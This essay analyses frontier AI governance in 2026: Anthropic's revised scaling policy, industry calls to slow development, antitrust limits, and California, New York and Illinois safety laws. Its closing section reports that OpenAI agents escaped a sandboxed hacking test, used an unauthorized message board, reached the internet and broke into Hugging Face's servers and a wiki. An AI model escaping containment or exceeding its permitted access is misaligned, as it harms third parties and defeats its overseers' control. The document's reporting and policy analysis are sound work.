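Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added a statement that it remains free to pause in circumstances the appendix does not cover, which it described as clarifying what was already true. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This is a statement of attitude, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2.

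Oversight grew in some respects and shrank in others. Since late April, the Trust has been able to request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. But in February Anthropic had promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who hold regular clearance, and in July it reduced that to at least 200 employees. The rest see a version with minimal redactions.

The definition of "highly capable", which triggers both the competitor commitments and the mandatory outside review, also changed. In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the overall rate of AI progress doubles and the doubling plausibly comes from automated research. The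 second test compares progress with its past rate, so it would not be met if AI tools doubled the speed of research while other obstacles halved it.

In November the nonprofit evaluator METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its data and interview its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to AI itself, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic's threshold covers capabilities as a whole, not just well-specified tasks, and requires a rate twice the fastest the company has sustained without significant help from AI. Anthropic itself judges whether the threshold has been met.

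### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of a broken promise

Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

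Anthropic also found that governments had moved slowly and that politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and it thought the higher safety levels might be impossible to reach alone. It cites a report in which the research organization RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

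These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had stopped.

Critics saw a broken promise. The Next Web, a technology news site, included the rewrite in a timeline of what it called Anthropic's safety paradox and said the company had "weakened its own safety pledge". A promise to pause is valuable only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before that point. Its own account supports the criticism. Anthropic says it chose to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels, and it concedes in the new text that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

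In Anthropic's defense, the policy was always voluntary, and the company announced the change. Leaving in place a promise it expected to break would have misled people for longer. But employees who joined because of the 2023 pledge, and officials who took it as a reason to hold off regulating, could not enforce it.

Even without rivals, Anthropic would have faced ambiguous tests and unattainable security, but it could have waited for both to improve. Competition turned these technical problems into reasons to drop the pledge. This reading relies on Anthropic's account of its own motives, and the company has an obvious interest in blaming its competitors.

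OpenAI had already taken a similar position in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which said that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to do so only after confirming that the risk had really changed, acknowledging the adjustment publicly, and concluding that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

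OpenAI's clause leaves its requirements in place until a rival releases something dangerous. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic assumes it may have to proceed without adequate safeguards, and promises more only if it is well ahead or its competitors are careful. On paper, OpenAI's commitment is therefore firmer. Both companies decide for themselves whether the conditions apply, and under either policy one reckless developer can give all the others a reason to lower their standards.

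### Employees and executives ask for a slowdown

If no company will stop alone, companies would have to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. It warns that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

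That is a request for the ability to slow down later, and it commits no company to anything. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

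Company leaders decide how fast their companies move, so their statements are good evidence of the pressure they feel. Those statements are weaker evidence that the pressure leaves them no choice, because asking the government to act is easier than giving up a lead.

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The essay followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, summarizes the three steps that Amodei proposed:

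- Companies would give outside evaluators continuing access to their work.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as possible.

Leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, but their agreement was much narrower than a commitment to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to give evaluators offices, badges, laptops and access like an employee's, without waiting for anyone else to do so. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said the company would do the same. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing beyond 2026 while it continued its safety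 work. The Council on Foreign Relations records only that the leaders of Google and xAI agreed. Limits on the rate of progress, the part of Amodei's plan that would slow companies down, depended on cooperation between companies and help from governments, and President Donald Trump pushed back against the idea.

Connor Martin, the Council's expert, describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, though, assurance would not help, because each side does better by racing even if it knows that the other will slow down. Only an outside penalty can change the result. If assurance would be enough, the companies face a coordination problem, in which each would rather slow down as long as the others do.

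Whether the companies face a coordination problem or a true prisoner's dilemma affects which remedy could work. Outside evaluators who can see whether a rival is keeping its word might solve a coordination problem, but they would do little in a prisoner's dilemma unless somebody punished companies that broke it. The companies' statements fit a coordination problem, but a company that intended to race would have reason to make the same statements.

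### Does antitrust law stand in the way?

Rivals who agree to slow down may also be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts are usually hostile to competitors who jointly limit what they sell. Good intentions are a weak defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, and held that such arguments should be made to Congress.

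European competition law also covers agreements on the pace of technical development, not just on prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement made the products worse for the public, whereas a pause on dangerous AI is meant to protect people.

Much of what the companies discussed in September raises little legal difficulty. A company that decides on its own to slow down or admit evaluators has made no agreement with a rival. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, as the signatories of the July statement did. Rivals can usually also share safety research and develop testing standards, if they do not use the exchange to coordinate releases. A law that limited the pace of development would apply to each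 company directly, so the companies would not need to agree on anything.

The antitrust risk is greatest for a private agreement to delay training or releases, which would also do the most to end a race. Antitrust law therefore strengthens the case for involving the government, as Amodei proposes, but it is a poor reason to do nothing in the meantime. According to ABC News, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

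### What the companies held back

Companies sometimes give up a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, then its most powerful model, from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected organizations access first so they could repair their systems. Amodei later called the model perhaps the most emblematic example of AI's power and risks, citing the danger to banks, infrastructure and national security. No law required Anthropic to restrict the model, and the February policy did not clearly require it to either.

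The restriction is hard to explain if the first company to release a model always wins. But Anthropic may have given up less than it seemed, because it could still use the model and provide it to important customers. The restriction was also temporary. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown and then "released that model anyway".

Anthropic made its larger concession on November 30, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. He argued that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable" but that the industry had to slow down. ABC News reports that the delay is at least six weeks, that no particular incident prompted it, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory. *Anthropic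 delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the models already on sale remain available.

The essay described two other kinds of restraint, which some news reports confused with the training delay. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" it required. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of one model while it improved its monitoring, according to passages quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, matters because a model that helps design its successor can speed up progress before any customer sees it.

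Six weeks is a significant delay in this market, nearly half of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed its closed equivalent in early December. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, many from the teams that build its models.

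But Anthropic will do much less alone than it wants the law to require of everyone. Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic itself will try 14 days. Some of the difference may be ordinary caution about a new procedure. The rest is a rough measure of how much competition reduces the restraint a willing company will practice.

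The slowdown had also not stopped new releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, eight weeks after Amodei's first essay, and Epoch AI gave it the highest score yet on an index that combines many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. These releases do not contradict Amodei's promise, since he had warned in September that progress would "still seem fast", but they show that the September consensus had changed little for customers or regulators by the end of the year.

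### What restraint cost

AI stocks fell after the September statements, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, less than two weeks after it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. If investors had thought the delay would lose Anthropic the race, its shares should have fallen.

The rise in the share price does not establish that investors reward caution. Nolan reports that rumors of a major Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the preceding weekend, and newly listed shares are volatile. Investors may also have thought the model would be worth more if it was more secure, or that a six-week delay mattered less than Amodei said. Still, the rise is some evidence against the claim that financial markets make every pause impossible.

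Amodei argues that responsible conduct can bring commercial benefits, an effect he calls a "race to the top". Recruits who choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the same practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so this could plausibly counter the pressure for speed. It works best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy easily. Embedded evaluators fit that description, and OpenAI promised to copy them within days, but a long pause fits it much less well.

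The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the strategy requires Anthropic to race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to influence how others race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and points out that Amodei himself admits a company can set an example without being in the lead. Amodei replies in effect that the leader has more influence. That may be true, but a company could use the same argument to justify almost any acceleration, because moving further ahead always brings more influence.

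Amodei and Mowshowitz agree about the law. Amodei wants legislation that requires risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and that limits self-improving AI and the general pace of development. He prefers blocking models that lack adequate safeguards to rationing computing power, because a company can then move faster by making its models safer. He also opposes weakening liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care, but says liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz accepts both points. Under such a rule, a company would lose less by waiting because its competitors would have to wait too.

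Softer commitments have had some success. Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027 to build an internal method that finds ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished in October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Public goals that take staff time and money can evidently motivate a company. This goal did not require Anthropic to hold back a product, so meeting it is little evidence that the company would meet one that did.

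### Dissent inside the companies

Employees can restrain their company if they can raise concerns without losing their jobs. Coxon's resignation did more to start the September debate than any clause in a safety framework. Later, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest outside its headquarters where more than 100 people called for a ban on AI that improves itself.

A dispute at OpenAI involved three safety researchers who had wanted to stay at the company, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

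The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way the company had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. A company has good reason to protect sensitive information, especially if it could help someone steal or misuse a model, and employees can break a reasonable rule for a good cause. Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied its rules fairly.

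The dispute bears directly on the promise OpenAI had made a month earlier. An evaluator with a badge and a laptop still depends on staff to explain what the data mean and where to look. If employees believe that talking frankly with an evaluator could get them fired, the evaluator will learn less, and competitors will have less reason to trust that OpenAI is keeping its side of a bargain. Anthropic's policy includes a promise to protect staff who report breaches of it from retaliation, but Anthropic can amend that promise as it amended the pledge to pause.

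## California's SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it

Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause because no law held the company to it. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, makes some promises of this kind legally binding. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. All three laws rely mainly on disclosure. They require a company to describe how it manages the most serious risks and then do what it described, but they don't let a state block a model because it is dangerous.

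### Who must publish what

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties, and the fine, apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish and report some things, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

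A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics. These include how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what protections it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of internal deployment. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

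The act defines "catastrophic" narrowly, covering only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The act does not cover harm that builds up one user at a time, however many people it affects.

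Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, no later than the day of release. Every report must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

Release means making the model available to a third party. A company doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use, however capable the model is.

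### What only the state sees

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

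The public cannot obtain any of these documents under California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office will give the legislature and the governor a yearly report of combined, anonymized information on incidents. Because the law covers so few companies, the office may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years.

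Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model got around its controls could help someone repeat it. But secrecy also limits how much the law can help establish liability, because a confidential report may help the state discover harm but doesn't help a victim trace that harm to a company.

### Who may speak up

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates.

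But SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this limit to late amendments. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but not warnings about dangers that break no law.

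The act also lists who may receive a protected report: the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators, so these provisions would not clearly protect an employee for talking to METR, whatever the facts of OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed in October.

### What the developer decides

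Under SB 53, each company decides which capabilities count as dangerous, which protections are adequate, whether outsiders test its models, and when a model has changed enough to need a new report. It can also rewrite its framework at any time. The law would therefore have let Anthropic drop its pause pledge, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

While a framework is in force, however, the company must comply with it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to do so when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework required any model that posed a high cybersecurity risk to have safeguards against deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as high risk, and the Midas Project said the company appeared to have released it without those safeguards. OpenAI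 replied that the group had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also operate autonomously for long periods.

The dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53's design, since a company that can be fined only for breaking its own promises has a reason to make vague ones. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, described the law's minimum as adopting a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicating honestly about it. Still, SB 53 allowed the group to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, not just its word.

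### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definitions and thresholds as California's SB 53. The table is based on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and a comparison of the three laws in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

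| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
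| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| First yearly incident report from the state | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these fines. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting duties. That power may matter more than the shorter deadline, because the office could respond to a new kind of risk without waiting for the legislature.

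Illinois went furthest, with the first mandatory audits of frontier developers in the United States. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and gets access to unredacted documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

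The audit checks whether the company complied with the law, which largely means whether it followed its own framework. An auditor could therefore approve a company that follows a weak framework. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

### How the duties became thin

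California's legislature had already passed a stronger bill, SB 1047 by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It would have required developers to submit safety plans to the attorney general and to be able to shut down models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill, Gluck (2024) reports in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*.

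Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and adds a revenue test, so the narrow scope cannot have been his whole objection. A governor might reasonably accept a narrow disclosure law and reject a narrow law that imposes liability, but in that case liability would have been the deciding factor.

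After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and in July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 along the lines of their "trust, but verify" report, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. San Francisco Public Press reports that after technology lobbyists complained to Wiener, late amendments cut the fines, narrowed the whistleblower protections, relaxed incident reporting and removed independent audits. It is unclear who asked for each change because the legislature declined to release the correspondence. Anthropic endorsed the bill and spent $200,000 on lobbying over it. The bill passed in September.

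New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and it covered companies based on the cost of the computing power behind their models. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with the text of SB 53, according to sources cited in Axios's *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

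Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the new state office. They also required companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, which offers a modest defense against vague frameworks. But they lost the cost test and the ban on unsafe releases, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The revenue test that replaced the cost test exempts many Chinese developers and companies that have raised billions from investors but sell little. The maximum fines fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

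State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill with Assemblymember Alex Bores, blames lobbying for much of this. He told San Francisco Public Press that "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" during the negotiations. He said well-funded groups came into New York and paid for online ads and text messages against the bill. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, campaigned against Bores when he ran for Congress. Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their state lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

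The industry groups argued that the bill would stifle innovation without making anyone safer. One of them, the Chamber of Progress, wrote to Hochul that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Once California had acted, companies also had the practical argument that a second set of rules would add costs and might add little safety.

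Lobbying does not fully explain Hochul's proposal, which went further than the local industry group, Tech:NYC, had requested. The group had preferred some of the original wording, according to sources in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Hochul also received money from both sides. A dinner that Bores co-hosted for AI experts and engineers raised nearly $250,000 for her reelection, San Francisco Public Press reports, while a backer of Leading the Future helped her raise funds in San Francisco.

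The pacing problem explains even less. Legislators in both states understood the technology well enough to pass stricter bills, which a governor then vetoed or weakened. Nothing about AI forced either state to choose weak requirements. Competition may have contributed indirectly, because companies that expect to lose money by waiting have a reason to spend money to prevent rules that would delay them.

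### What the fines weigh

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year and only just qualifies as large. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

| Maximum fine | Share of $500m yearly revenue | Time to earn it at $50bn a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1m (all three laws, first violation) | 0.2% | 10.5 minutes |
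| $3m (New York and Illinois, later violations) | 0.6% | 32 minutes |
| $10m (RAISE as first passed, first violation) | 2% | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| $30m (RAISE as first passed, later violations) | 6% | 5 hours 15 minutes |

Whether a $1 million fine is enough depends on what it has to deter. It may well exceed the cost of the staff time needed to write a transparency report. But if the risk assessment is unfinished on the planned release date, the company can either delay the model or release it without the report. If a week's delay costs the $50 billion company 1% of that week's sales, it loses $9.6 million, nearly ten times the maximum fine.

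The real exposure could be larger, because SB 53 sets the fine per violation without specifying how to count violations. A prosecutor might count each missing document separately. A lawsuit could also make embarrassing records public. But the cap on each fine stays the same no matter how much harm results. SB 1047 would have based its heaviest fines on the cost of the computing power used to train the model, up to 10% for a first violation that caused harm. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum would have been $50 million.

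All three laws leave existing remedies intact, so a developer can still owe damages under general law. A rival bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would have limited that liability. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would have been liable for critical harm only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This would have given the public more information but weakened developers' financial reason to take care.

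### How much developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured disclosure since 2023 with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They score each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses the wages it pays for data labor. Ten companies averaged 37 in October 2023 (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues). The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025). Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happens once people use their models.

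Part of that fall comes from changes in the 2025 edition, which revised the indicators for the first time and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But Meta, which was in both editions, dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). The 13 companies fell into three groups, averaging about 75, 35 and 15, with IBM at the top (Stanford University, 2025). HAI infers that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. Competition alone does not seem to explain the secrecy, since companies in the same market differ so much.

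The 2025 edition came out weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve as a baseline but can't show the law's effects. Even perfect compliance might barely raise the scores, because SB 53 does not require companies to disclose their training data, labor practices or economic effects.

The timing of safety reports is closer to what the law covers, and developers' record on it before 2026 was poor. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental. It published the model card, which describes the model and its tests, about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

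SB 53 now forbids such delays for models above its threshold. However, the act does not count sharing a model with outsiders as a release if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and a company might argue that this exception covers an "experimental" version.

Complaints have continued under the law. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. No court has ruled on the accusation.

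The state has started to investigate OpenAI, but over a different matter, the Hugging Face breach. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with a subpoena about the breach on September 29, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

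### Evidence for later rules

The best defense of SB 53 is that it was meant to be followed by further rules. *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, calls the law a "critical first step" that mainly produces evidence. The state lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to document what they do, and uses what it learns to write better rules, which is one answer to the evidence dilemma.

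The report also says California still has to build up independent evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. One contributor has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the argument, but all three employers have a stake in how the law works.

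The plan depends on whether useful evidence reaches the people who write the rules. California's first yearly incident report is due only in January 2027, a year after the law took effect. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a model or order a test, so most verification must come from the attorney general, whistleblowers and outside groups. The law also collects evidence mostly after disasters, so it will collect little if it prevents them. It did not cover the OpenAI breach, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

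### The patchwork objection and federal preemption

Companies often object that separate state laws will create a patchwork of conflicting duties. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, also call the trend that Illinois joined a patchwork. So far, the objection is weak for frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common regulatory model, and Latham & Watkins tell clients that a company ready for California's and New York's laws needs only modest adjustments until the Illinois audits begin. But New York achieved that consistency by giving up most of what had made its bill stronger.

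Congress has repeatedly declined to *preempt* state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and another preemption attempt failed to get into that year's defense bill, as Dayen reports. In December, President Trump issued an executive order that aimed to limit state laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

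On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the most ambitious attempt at a compromise, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

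The draft's audit requirements were stricter than those of any state law. Preemption would therefore not necessarily widen the governance gap if the federal rules were strong and took effect before the state rules lapsed. The risk is that state laws are frozen immediately while the federal duties are delayed by a lack of funding, staff or regulations. The states have already prepared for a federal standard. California and New York can accept equivalent federal incident reporting in place of their own, and Illinois can accept a federal regime that also includes comparable audits.

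No such regime existed as of early December 2026. In June, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork to survive the change in control but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard. Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override his veto.

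## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach and the duty to report it

California's plan to learn from incidents depends on what counts as an incident, and a breach in July 2026 was a hard case. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The model that did most of this had never been released. OpenAI told the public and the EU's regulator about the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether any AI law required it to.

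### What became public, and when

| Date in 2026 | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| July 21 | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| July 28 | Hugging Face publishes a 23-page report, and OpenAI adds seven points to its own notice |
| August 5 | Two OpenAI employees describe the attack at a security conference |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |
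| September 5 | OpenAI confirms that its agents also took over a German wiki |
| September 16 | OpenAI publishes a disclosure framework and six more cases |

Hugging Face detected the attack but could not identify the attacker. Its notice, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, described an "agentic security-research harness" running on an unknown language model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's security staff found suspicious activity on its network after an alert on July 19. They connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

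OpenAI therefore disclosed the breach within two days of noticing it, but was late to notice. Its agents had been running code on Hugging Face's servers since July 11. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the managers who handled it did not know about the message board, and OpenAI restarted the tests within days.

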